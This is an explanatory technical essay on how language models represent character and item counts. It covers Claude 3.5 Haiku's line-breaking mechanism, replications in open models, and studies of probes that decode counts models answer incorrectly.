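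The researchers looked for a count of the characters since the last newline, including those in the current token. This count is a prefix sum of token lengths that restarts after every newline.

In the main example, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The 50-character limit isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines.

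To test Haiku systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

The count is an exact total, but the model only needs it to determine whether the next word is longer than the remaining space, which is closer to the sign version of the task. An error of a few characters therefore matters only when the word's length is close to the remaining space.

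### Why the count follows a curve

A linear regression on the residual stream after the second layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with Haiku storing the count as a distance along one direction, the way McDougall's small model stores the running mean, but doesn't establish it.

To test whether the model represents the count along a single direction, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream, one layer further on, over all tokens with the same count. The resulting 150 vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150, follow a twisting curve rather than the straight line that a single direction would produce, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance takes six dimensions. A regression can still succeed because the count rises steadily along the curve.

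Features can also describe this curve. They are directions in a large learned dictionary, and a combination of a few of them represents each activation. The dictionary for Haiku had 10 million features, and ten of them track the character count. Each of the ten is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. On the word "called" in the example, a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for roughly 45 to 65 are both active. Their relative strengths place the count between the two, so ten features are enough to approximate all 150 average vectors.

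Representing the count along a single direction would give too little resolution. If neighbouring counts must be one unit apart to be distinguishable from noise, the vector for 150 must be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation adds to the problem because it removes differences in length and leaves only differences in angle.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the residual stream adds a perpendicular part with a fixed length of 50 units. The vectors for counts of 1 and 2 then differ by 1.1 degrees, but those for 149 and 150 differ by only 0.1 degrees. If the 150 counts were spread evenly around a circle, every neighbouring pair would be 2.4 degrees apart and all the vectors would have the same length. A curve that twists through six dimensions can space them even further apart.

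A single direction would also make it hard to compare the count with the line width. If both numbers were stored along single directions, the attention score would be their product times a constant. Ignoring the constant, a count of 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250 against a width of 50 and 45 × 150 = 6,750 against 150. The head would respond more strongly to a line that is less than a third full than to one that is almost full. Storing the numbers along a curve lets a head rotate one set of vectors relative to the other so that the score is highest when the count is just below the width.

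Six dimensions can't hold 150 mutually perpendicular vectors, so the vectors for different counts interfere somewhat. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again, an effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They got the same pattern when they projected 150 artificial vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions. Compressing the counts should therefore produce ringing. The softmax in later heads largely suppresses the resulting false matches.

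### How a newline turns an average into a sum

Haiku's embedding table encodes the length of each token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the token embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle with a ripple in a third dimension. To count the characters in a line, the model adds up these lengths, mainly with attention.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe how one idealised head could do it. The head uses the last newline as an attention sink, meaning that the newline receives all the attention that nothing else takes up. Each token after the newline gets a fixed weight α, so after j tokens the newline has a weight of 1 − αj. The head writes nothing for the newline and writes a vector proportional to the length of each other token. If the lengths are l_1, ..., l_j, its output is

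α · l_1 + ... + α · l_j = α · (l_1 + ... + l_j)

The attention head's output is the character count times a constant, α. The attention weights still add up to 1, but the newline gets whatever weight is left over, so each token's weight stays the same as the line grows. Multiplying the output by 1/α therefore gives the count at every position, whereas with uniform attention the factor would change with position. No MLP is needed for this multiplication. Tokens before the newline get no attention, so the count restarts with each new line.

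Suppose α is 0.1 and the last line of the example has eight tokens with lengths 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7, counting each space as part of the word after it. After three tokens, the newline has a weight of 0.7 and the output is 1.9. After all eight, the newline has a weight of 0.2 and the output is 4.2. Multiplying by 10 gives the correct counts, 19 and 42.

The design works only for lines of up to 1/α tokens, here ten, because the newline's weight has then fallen to zero. It also requires the newline's attention score to fall as the line gets longer. After one token the newline needs nine times that token's weight, but after nine tokens it needs only the same weight as each of them. The head therefore needs some information about how many tokens have passed since the newline, which a position encoding could supply.

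### One head with invented numbers

The heads in Haiku's first layer each do part of the counting. A head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The heads differ in when this shift begins and how many recent tokens they attend to.

Gurnee and colleagues describe each head's output as an estimate based on the average token length, about four characters. For example, a head might attend to the newline for four tokens and then spread its attention over four more. While it attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must have at least eight tokens, so the head's basic estimate is 8 × 4 = 32 characters. It raises this estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

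For the worked example, suppose the head gives each recent token a weight of 1/4, and the correction adds 4 for each character above the average and subtracts 4 for each one below. An average token then has a value of 32, and the tokens of 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters have values of 28, 20, 36 and 44.

| Token | element | with | atomic | number | 13 | , | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
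| Length | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| True count | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 42 |
| Weight on the newline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Head's estimate | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 25 | 32 |

At "also", for example, the estimate is

(16 + 28 + 20 + 36) / 4 = 25

From the fifth token through the eighth, the head's estimate rises by exactly the length of each token: 3, 1, 5 and 7. The estimate at the eighth token is still 10 too low because the head counts the first four tokens as 16 characters when they have 26. After that, the head has no attention weight left to shift, so its estimate stays near 32 however long the line becomes. Other heads have to count the characters at the beginning and in the rest of the line.

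The exact match between tokens five and eight depends on the chosen correction. A real head is less tidy, and it writes a vector that makes some counts more likely and others less likely, rather than a single number. One head that Gurnee and colleagues examined attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, supporting counts of 5 to 20 and suppressing counts of 30 to 80. After that, its output favors a count of about 40. If the tokens it reads have fewer than four characters, its support shifts towards 10 to 35, and if they have five or more, it shifts away from that range. Most of the counting heads also attend more to long tokens than to short ones, so token length affects the attention weights as well as the values.

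### How the heads combine

Each important head in the first layer writes roughly along its own direction. The heads respond to different stretches of the line, so their sum moves mainly along one head's direction for the first few tokens and then turns towards another's, forming a curve. A single head could not produce this curve from the embeddings, because its output is only a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs.

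Gurnee and colleagues measured how well these outputs predict the true count. The five key heads in the first layer give an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers give 0.97. This cuts the unexplained variance from 7 to 3 per cent and the typical error by about a third. Like the first-layer heads, the second-layer heads respond to token lengths, but they can also read and refine the first layer's estimate.

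Gurnee and colleagues found that attention outputs affect the count representation four times as much as MLP outputs do, so they left the MLPs out of their analysis. The eleven heads therefore account for most of the mechanism, but not all of it.

The resulting count is approximate. Probes trained to identify the exact count after the second layer had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, about the length of one token. This is consistent with the regression's R² of 0.985, which would also correspond to a typical error of about 5 if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. McDougall's one-layer model, by contrast, averages its inputs almost exactly with a single head, but it handles only a small set of numbers and performs no other task.

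### What happens when researchers change the count

Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it. Later attention heads attend to that newline when the current line's character count is slightly below the stored width. Several of these heads, each with a different offset, together indicate how many characters remain. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

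If this account is right, changing the count should change where the model breaks the line. In one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count subspace, the dimensions that hold most of the variation between the 150 average vectors. The model's loss rose sharply when the correct next token was a newline and hardly at all otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

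This test shows that line breaks depend on the subspace, but not that the model reads a particular number from it. For that, they replaced the count in the aluminum example. They subtracted the average activation for tokens with a count of 42, added the average for another count c, and repeated this for a range of values of c. In symbols,

a_patched = a_original − μ_42 + μ_c

The researchers substituted the count in three neighbouring early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", setting the count for "also" six characters lower to keep the two consistent. "Aluminum" and its full stop need ten characters, so with a limit of 50 the model should stop breaking the line once the substituted count c falls to about 40. The substitution changed the model's decision, even when they confined it to the six dimensions of the curve. This is the large-model counterpart of moving the running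 mean along u in a small network. It is stronger evidence than the ablation, because general damage to the model would not make the line break depend on the size of the substituted count.

A third test changed the input instead of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other contexts in which the counting heads are active, and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to the string "@@" in git diffs. These files list the changes made to a piece of code, and in them it makes sense to start counting from the "@@". The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it doesn't have this meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

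They tried 180 two-character insertions to find out whether any odd string would do this. The original prompt gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most insertions lowered that probability moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few lowered it drastically, and most of these were strings that occur in code or as delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The drop correlated with how much attention the inserted string drew away from the usual target.

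The correlation supports the account but doesn't show which count went wrong. The diverted attention starts from newlines, where the model measures the width of finished lines, so "@@" may distort that measurement, the current count, or both. In a related experiment, the model was asked directly which of two texts was shorter. A "@@" inside one of them could reverse the answer, unless the part after the "@@" was longer than the other text, as one would expect if the model restarts its count at the "@@".

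### Why probing and patching failed at first

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line-breaking with probes and patching alone, which they report "turned out poorly". They didn't yet know which quantities to look for, and trained probes on mixtures such as the current position combined with the line width. They also looked for the line width in the wrong places because they didn't expect the model to store it only at newlines. Their first probes were one-dimensional regressions, which can't reveal a curve.

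The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features on one prompt influence one another and the output. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, separate features for the current position and for the width of the previous line fed into features for the distance to the limit. The researchers therefore treated the count and the width as two variables, and the overlapping ranges of the features suggested a curve.

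The features were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed related to newlines, and examples of text that activated them didn't show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths and character counts. Even then, a list of features and their interactions is a complicated description of what is geometrically a single curve.

The difficulty is smaller in a network trained only on running totals, because the task defines the quantity to probe. Patching also worked in Haiku once the researchers knew what to patch, since replacing one average with another is a form of patching. The main lesson is that researchers need to identify the quantity before they probe or patch it. In a language model, a probe or patch can fail even when the model has the count, because the researcher chose the wrong variable, token or shape.

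Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, allows for uncertainty in its count, or handles a next word made of several tokens. They based their account of the individual heads on attention patterns and weights, while their interventions on activations tested the combined count.

### Do open models count in the same way?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, it measured how often the top prediction was a newline where one belonged, and how well a linear probe could read the character count from the best layer.

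| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for the Gemma-3 family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for the GPT-2 family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, scored 19.7 per cent, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more, especially how much of it has fixed-width lines.

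A model's probe score doesn't closely predict how well it places newlines. The two Pythia models have similar R² values, but one places newlines correctly nearly twice as often. Gemma-3-4B has a low R², although the models in its family do well. This weak match is unsurprising, because a linear probe measures only one aspect of a curved representation, and placing a newline also depends on the line width and the next word.

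The geometry in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B resembles Haiku's. The average vectors for successive counts form a smooth curve, but three dimensions capture at least 93.9 per cent of the variance, whereas in Haiku it takes six to capture 95 per cent. Llama and Gemma-2 also have features that are active over limited ranges of counts, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2 that peaks near 69.

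The best layer was never one of the first two, whereas Haiku's count is already accurate there. The test could explain part of this difference. Every line was wrapped at 150 characters, so the count and the remaining space always add up to 150, and a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. In a later layer, such as Gemma-3's eighteenth, the probe might be detecting the remaining space rather than the count.

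These results are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with interventions. The error is the number of characters by which a predicted line break misses the target width, after allowing for the length of the next word. At a width of 150 characters, removing the three main dimensions of the count from layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. Replacing the activity in the count dimensions with its average, instead of setting it to zero, gave almost the same result, so the choice of zero does not explain the increase.

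Todd and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner curve would improve the model. They trained a small addition to the early layers' weights so that the counts would lie closer to an ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. Over line widths of up to 300, this reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6. Part of the original error came from a minority of line breaks that were 40 to 100 or more characters too early.

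Copying only the three helix coordinates from the retrained model into the original one barely reduced the error, from 13.5 to 12.9, so the improvement didn't come from the helix alone. Copying the 1,024 directions, out of 4,096, in which the two models differed most recovered about 68 per cent of the improvement. One possible reason is that the probes used to define the helix read the count from directions on which the model hardly depends. Removing those three probe directions had little effect at widths of up to 150, unlike removing the three main dimensions of the average vectors.

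The helix also fits well only over a limited range of character counts. It explained 69 per cent of the variance in the helix coordinates for counts of 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300. In T-Tech's analysis, the curves of the three larger models all complete one turn in about 155 characters, close to the chosen line width of 150. The apparent shape may therefore depend partly on which counts the researchers include.

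A much larger open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also compares a count with a target. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom also worked on the Haiku study, found three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the model approaches a target length, for example when it has to write a ten-word sentence. One head responds most fairly early in the sentence and then fades, another becomes active around the middle, and the third peaks at the end. The vectors for the current position and the target length lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

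Dunefsky and colleagues also tested target lengths that the prompt only implies. The prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the model had to end a third. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. This supports the idea that the model stores a target length at the marker that closes a string, as Haiku stores the line width at a newline.

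None of these three studies traces how early heads add up token lengths, so the detailed evidence for that step comes only from Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues have published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, where other researchers could look for the same counting heads.

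## Can a language model hold a correct count and still report the wrong number?

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count to place line breaks and never has to state the number. When researchers ask open language models for a count directly, the models often answer incorrectly, even for ten repetitions of a single word. In four studies from 2026, probes that read the count from the same models' activations were more accurate than the models' answers.

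- Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples.
- Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked how many cats a passage mentions when it also mentions other animals.
- Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked how often a letter occurs in a word.
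- Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked for the number of items in a bracketed list.

Each answer is the last value of a prefix sum of 0s and 1s, so the models have to give an exact total, though the range of possible totals is small.

| Task | Models | Probe | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | five, 1 to 7 billion parameters | R² above 0.99 in the best cases | three of the five wrong on ten words |
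| Animals in a passage | mainly Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 13.7% |
| Letters in a word | twelve, 2 to 9 billion | above 80% in most layers | close to chance (33%) |
| Words in a list | seven, 14 to 72 billion | 92–98% | 30–89% |

### How exact is a decodable count?

A probe with an R² close to 1 can still give the wrong count when its output is rounded to the nearest whole number. Venkatesh trained each probe on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words, a range with a variance of 14. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5 per cent of that variance unexplained, so the typical error is 0.84. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding gives the right count only about 45 per cent of the time.

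Llama-3.2-3B has this R² at the layer where, according to Venkatesh, the wrong answer becomes fixed. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B has an R² of 0.997 at the corresponding layer, which implies that the count read from that layer would be right more than 98 per cent of the time. The evidence that the exact count is readable where the answer goes wrong is therefore much stronger for the smaller model.

Probe scores also don't predict which models answer correctly. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B both counted ten apples correctly, with final-layer R² of 0.86 and 0.84. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, but its R² was higher, at 0.93.

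### Could the probe be reading the position instead?

In Venkatesh's lists, every word is one token and is included in the count. The position of the last token in the prompt therefore equals the count plus a constant, so a probe that reads the position would appear to read the count perfectly.

The scores by layer fit this explanation. At the embedding layer of Llama-3.2-1B, R² was −0.17. The last token is the same in all 13 prompts, so its embedding contains no information about the count, and the probe can do no better than predict the average count of the other 12 prompts. That gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², which is −0.17. After one transformer layer, R² exceeded 0.99. One attention layer with a start token can encode the position, so this jump would occur whether or not the model counts apples.

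A list of nine apples and one banana would distinguish the number of apples, 9, from the length of the list, 10. All five models gave the wrong number of apples for this list, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10. None of the prompts used to train the probes included an item that didn't belong to the category being counted.

Ait Hou and colleagues have the same problem with their lists of common words. They could test for it by applying the probe to lists of random strings, which take about four times as many tokens per item. Their methods include this transfer test, but their main results give no figures for it. The models' answers are somewhat reassuring. All seven models counted random strings 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than common words, so they don't simply convert the number of tokens into an answer.

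The same study found that a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 words never gave the right count for lists of 11 to 15, and its predictions levelled off at about 10. Regression on a curve like the one in Haiku would fail this way, because the direction that fits one stretch of the curve doesn't fit the next.

Garcia largely avoids the problem by combining every count with several passage lengths, spacings and distractor settings, so longer passages are no more likely to contain more cats. A probe at the last prompt token in an early layer of Qwen3-8B reached an R² of 0.993, and its rounded output matched the correct count 96 per cent of the time.

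With letter counts, the probe might do the counting instead of the model. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter. Suppose a vector contains one number for "the second letter is p" and another for "the third letter is p". A linear probe for p can add them, even if the model has only stored the spelling of "apple" and never counted its letters. Testing the probes on new words rules out memorised words but not this addition.

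The letter probes were also less accurate at the position where the model has to answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy was above 80 per cent at the last token of the word but consistently below 80 per cent at the last token of the prompt. Some of the information therefore doesn't reach the answer position in an easily readable form, which is a different failure from losing it in the last layers.

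### Do late layers overwrite a correct answer?

Both Venkatesh and Datta et al. used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. It shows which answer the model would give if the remaining layers were skipped.

For a list of ten apples in Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number was 12 on entering layer 14, still 12 after attention, and 8 after the MLP. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count, but the 12 it replaced was also wrong, and 12 was the top-ranked number there for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top-ranked number before the decisive MLP was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it was right for only one of them. Any exact count at these layers can be read only with the probe.

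Venkatesh ablated the MLP to test whether it is responsible for the error. In both models, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with zeros, and in the larger one also tried replacing it with its average over lists of different words.

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
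| Llama-3.2-3B, MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MLP set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the smaller model, ablating the MLP corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The MLP affects the output, but removing it does not uncover a correct count. In the larger model, the average gave three right answers and three that were off by one, which better supports the overwriting account. Each condition used a single prompt, so these results cover only a few particular lists.

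Separators had a clearer effect. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words, Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly, and the same MLP now favoured the right answer. The error therefore depends on the format. But separators also change the input to the earlier layers, so this result doesn't show that the model already held the correct count without them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports in one place that commas correct the answer and in another that no separator does.

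In the letter task, most of the base models followed one of two patterns. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Datta and colleagues estimate that in Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP, the final attention heads and the final MLP shift about 4, 9 and 8 per cent of the probability away from the right answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP accounts for nearly all of a 7.5 per cent shift.

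They interpret these components as suppressing a correct answer, but the choice of examples makes this hard to judge. They used only prompts that the model got wrong, and measured how much more probable the model's answer was than the right one. This gap has to be positive at the end, and it is close to zero in layers where neither number has much probability, so it must rise somewhere. A late MLP that raises the probability of "1" on every prompt would produce the same rise, and it would help on words where the right answer is 1.

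The patching results add some causal evidence. Restoring the clean activation of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B lowered the restoration score by 10 to 15 per cent. No attention head specialised in carrying the letter count to the answer, but several had small effects, which would fit a count that reaches the answer position through weak signals spread across heads.

### Are the count and the digits at right angles?

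Garcia proposes a geometric explanation. The logit for a digit is the dot product of the final vector and that digit's row in the unembedding matrix. If a larger count moves the vector only in directions perpendicular to the digits' rows, the digit logits stay the same.

In Qwen3-8B, the absolute cosine between the count probe's weights and the number rows averaged 0.016, and no layer's average exceeded 0.032. Random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions gave 0.013. A probe for the token the model was about to output gave 0.115, so alignment is possible in a space this large.

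However, a probe's weights don't have to point in the direction the activations move as the count grows. Garcia found a cosine of 0.038 using the differences between the average vectors for each count, and 0.040 using the main direction of variation, both about three times the random value. On varied natural-language prompts, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7 per cent of the time even though the probe's cosine was only 0.015, so a low cosine can't by itself explain why the model fails on other prompts.

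Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent when the output had to be one of these digits, but it was zero in free generation. The nine retrained rows act as a linear classifier of the final vector, so this repair is close to using a probe as the output layer. The result shows that the information is usable, but not that the original model used it. *RepProbe* (2026) similarly compares a linear probe on the final state with the model's own answers, in video language models that count repeated actions. The probe was more accurate than the answers, which clustered on a few numbers.

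A second repair added small trainable matrices to the attention heads' query and value weights throughout the network. Accuracy in free generation then reached 83.1 per cent on a mixture of counting and addition, compared with 7.2 per cent for the original model on the animal task. This is a practical improvement, but the training may have built a new counting method rather than connected an existing one to the output.

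A comparison of repairs makes the geometric account less certain. In one training run on the animal task, changing the query and value weights gave 63.5 per cent accuracy, and the logit lens ranked the correct digit 9th in the vocabulary. Changing the MLPs instead gave 96 per cent accuracy, but the correct digit ranked only 3,384th. The most accurate repair therefore left the count harder for the output matrix to decode than a less accurate one did. Garcia attributes the MLP result to a general gain in capacity.

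### Why one repair does not fit every model

The list-counting study tested whether models that make the same mistake make it for the same reason. Qwen2.5-32B counted 10 common words correctly every time, but was right on only 5 per cent of lists of 11, often answering 12. Gemma-2-27B also tended to replace odd counts with nearby even ones. OLMo-2-32B concentrated its errors on a few medium-sized numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B usually answered too low.

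Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5. They chose the layer using half of the failures and tested the change on the rest. It corrected 20 per cent of the odd-length failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 25 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma-2-27B. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

The researchers also moved the activations from the average for the wrong answer towards the average for the true count. This corrected at best 28 to 43 per cent of the failures across the three models, but again made some correct answers wrong. Gemma's accuracy on a sample of lists it had previously counted correctly fell from 100 to 35 per cent. If a late component merely blocked a correct count, removing its influence should not cause so many new errors. These results suggest that the same components contribute to right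 and wrong answers.

In these studies, wrong answers follow regular patterns and late layers help to produce them, but the researchers disagree about which components are at fault. Venkatesh attributes the errors to one or a few MLPs, Datta and colleagues include the final attention heads, and Garcia emphasises the output matrix and the attention layers before it. Since the tasks, prompts and models differ, several of these accounts could be right.

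Model size doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. On lists, accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 57.5 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70.4 at 32 billion and 88.7 at 72 billion. But Llama-3.1-70B scored 46.5 per cent, less than the smallest of these Qwen models. On repeated words, Qwen2.5-3B succeeded while Llama-3.2-3B failed. On letters, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were no more reliable than those with 2 to 3 billion. Instruction tuning also changes the errors. In Qwen2.5-32B, it widened the gap between even and odd list lengths from 47 to 77 percentage points.

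Tokenisation affects letter counting and list counting differently. Although tokens don't show their letters, probes on individual tokens in Qwen2.5-3B recovered letter counts with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the first layers. In a list, the items are already visible, and counting was no harder when they were random strings that split into more tokens. But random strings are also more distinctive than common words, which may have offset any difficulty added by the extra tokens.

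Another test used lists with one two-word item, such as "new york". When the list had an even number of items, Qwen2.5-32B answered with the number of items 65 to 78 per cent of the time and with the number of separate words at most 12.5 per cent, so it was mostly counting items. These results rule out a simple token count as the explanation for list errors, but they don't show whether it explains errors in counting letters.

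### How written steps help

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that transformers fail at counting because their layers don't provide enough sequential steps to count one item at a time. This argument applies only to counting item by item, since uniform attention can in principle collect a whole count in one step. Writing out the items lets a model count them one at a time, because each written item adds another pass through the network.

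The effect can be large. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B to enumerate the items before answering, both models scored 98 to 100 per cent on odd and even lengths. Without this instruction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored only 40 per cent on lists of common words, even though it was trained to reason.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hasani and colleagues on inputs that are already divided into parts, so that the model has to combine the partial counts. The accuracies above show why this could help. With common words, Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted 90 per cent of lists of 5, every list of 10 and no list of 15. If it counted a list of 15 as separate lists of 10 and 5, with independent errors and correct addition, its expected accuracy would be 90 per cent, which is a calculation rather than a measured result.

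Shan and colleagues studied a harder task, in which 1 to 20 records of city scores are scattered through a long text. They compared direct answers with written reasoning in 12 pairs, most of them the same model in two modes. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100 per cent for 3 records, 30 per cent for 10 and zero for 20. Averaged over all counts and text lengths up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the pair.

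The mechanism was examined mainly in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When these models answer directly, certain attention heads in the middle and later layers spread their attention over all the records. Removing these heads at the answer position changed Qwen's count by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true number, compared with 4.0 per cent for random heads in the same layers. The figures for Gemma were 24.7 and 6.0 per cent.

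An average over the records could be enough to recover the count. The vector at the end of each record carries some information about its running index, which is 1 for the first record, 2 for the second, and so on. If a head averaged these indices over N records with equal weights, its output would be

(1 + 2 + ... + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

Four records give an average of 2.5 and five give 3, so the average still identifies the count. Shan and colleagues don't claim that the heads compute this formula, but the formula shows how storing prefix sums at the records would preserve the count, which averaging normally loses.

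The stored indices are imprecise, though. In Qwen, a regression recovered them with an R² of 0.91, but a classifier that chose the index with the nearest average vector was right only 46 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible because, for indices from 1 to 10, this R² implies a typical error of 0.86, so rounding would give the right index about 44 per cent of the time. Moving the activations at the last record along the regression direction also did not reliably raise or lower the model's answer.

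### Which parts carry the count during reasoning?

When the model reasons in writing, different attention heads fetch the records one at a time, much as the iteration head does in small transformers. Just before the model writes an item, these heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. Removing them raised the rate at which the model failed to write the correct next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Removing random heads raised it by only 10 points in Qwen and 6.7 in Gemma.

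The vectors at the ends of the written items carry the running index much more clearly than those at the original records. In Qwen, the classifier identified the index 98 per cent of the time, but these traces contained consecutive numbers, so it could have been detecting the index from the text. Shan and colleagues therefore used unnumbered lists for their patching test.

The researchers replaced the vectors of one written item with those of the next, for example by putting the fourth item's vectors at the third item. Without the patch, the model should write record 4 next. If later layers use the patched vectors to determine how many items are done, it should write record 5 instead. Qwen skipped ahead in this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched an item with its own vectors, Qwen skipped ahead in 0 of 30 trials and Gemma in 2 of 30.

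After a successful skip, the model continued with the following record in 24 of 24 and 20 of 21 cases, so the patched vectors do guide the enumeration. They might do so without encoding a number, because they also contain the record's content. If they identify the city in record 4, attention could find that city in the text and move to the next record. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors carry both kinds of information. A donor with the same index but a different city would help separate them.

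Another test held the written trace fixed and set the activations of the original records to zero. Accuracy did not change, staying at 97 per cent in Qwen and 70 per cent in Gemma. Zeroing the trace's activations instead reduced accuracy to 1 per cent in Qwen and 15 per cent in Gemma. Zeroing activations is a crude intervention, but the contrast shows that once the models have written out the records, they take the final answer from the trace and no longer need the originals.

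Shan and colleagues also trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to count characters. The one trained with unnumbered lists of the matching characters reached 95 per cent accuracy and learned heads that fetch one character at a time. The one trained without lists reached only 21 per cent and learned heads that attend broadly. Ordinary next-token training on written lists is therefore enough to produce one-at-a-time retrieval.

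### Does writing create the count or only expose it?

If a model already has an exact count, writing out steps may only help it report that count. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tests whether the steps do this or instead create a count that the model lacks when it answers directly. Its models receive one letter per conversational turn and then choose which of two target letters occurred more often. This is close to finding the sign of a running total that adds +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for distractors. During reasoning, the models go back over the letters and write intermediate counts, and the final step attends to these counts. The paper takes this as evidence that reasoning creates explicit counts.

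That evidence shows that the model can use written counts as new text when it answers, but it might also hold an unwritten count. Garcia's results suggest that it sometimes does. In short passages, replacing Qwen3-8B's answer with the rounded output of a probe gave 96 per cent accuracy in free generation, without any written steps. In Shan and colleagues' texts of about 10,000 tokens, the running index could be identified from the same model's vectors at the records less than half the time. Better readout could therefore solve much of the short task, but the long task probably requires the model to form a more exact count as it writes.
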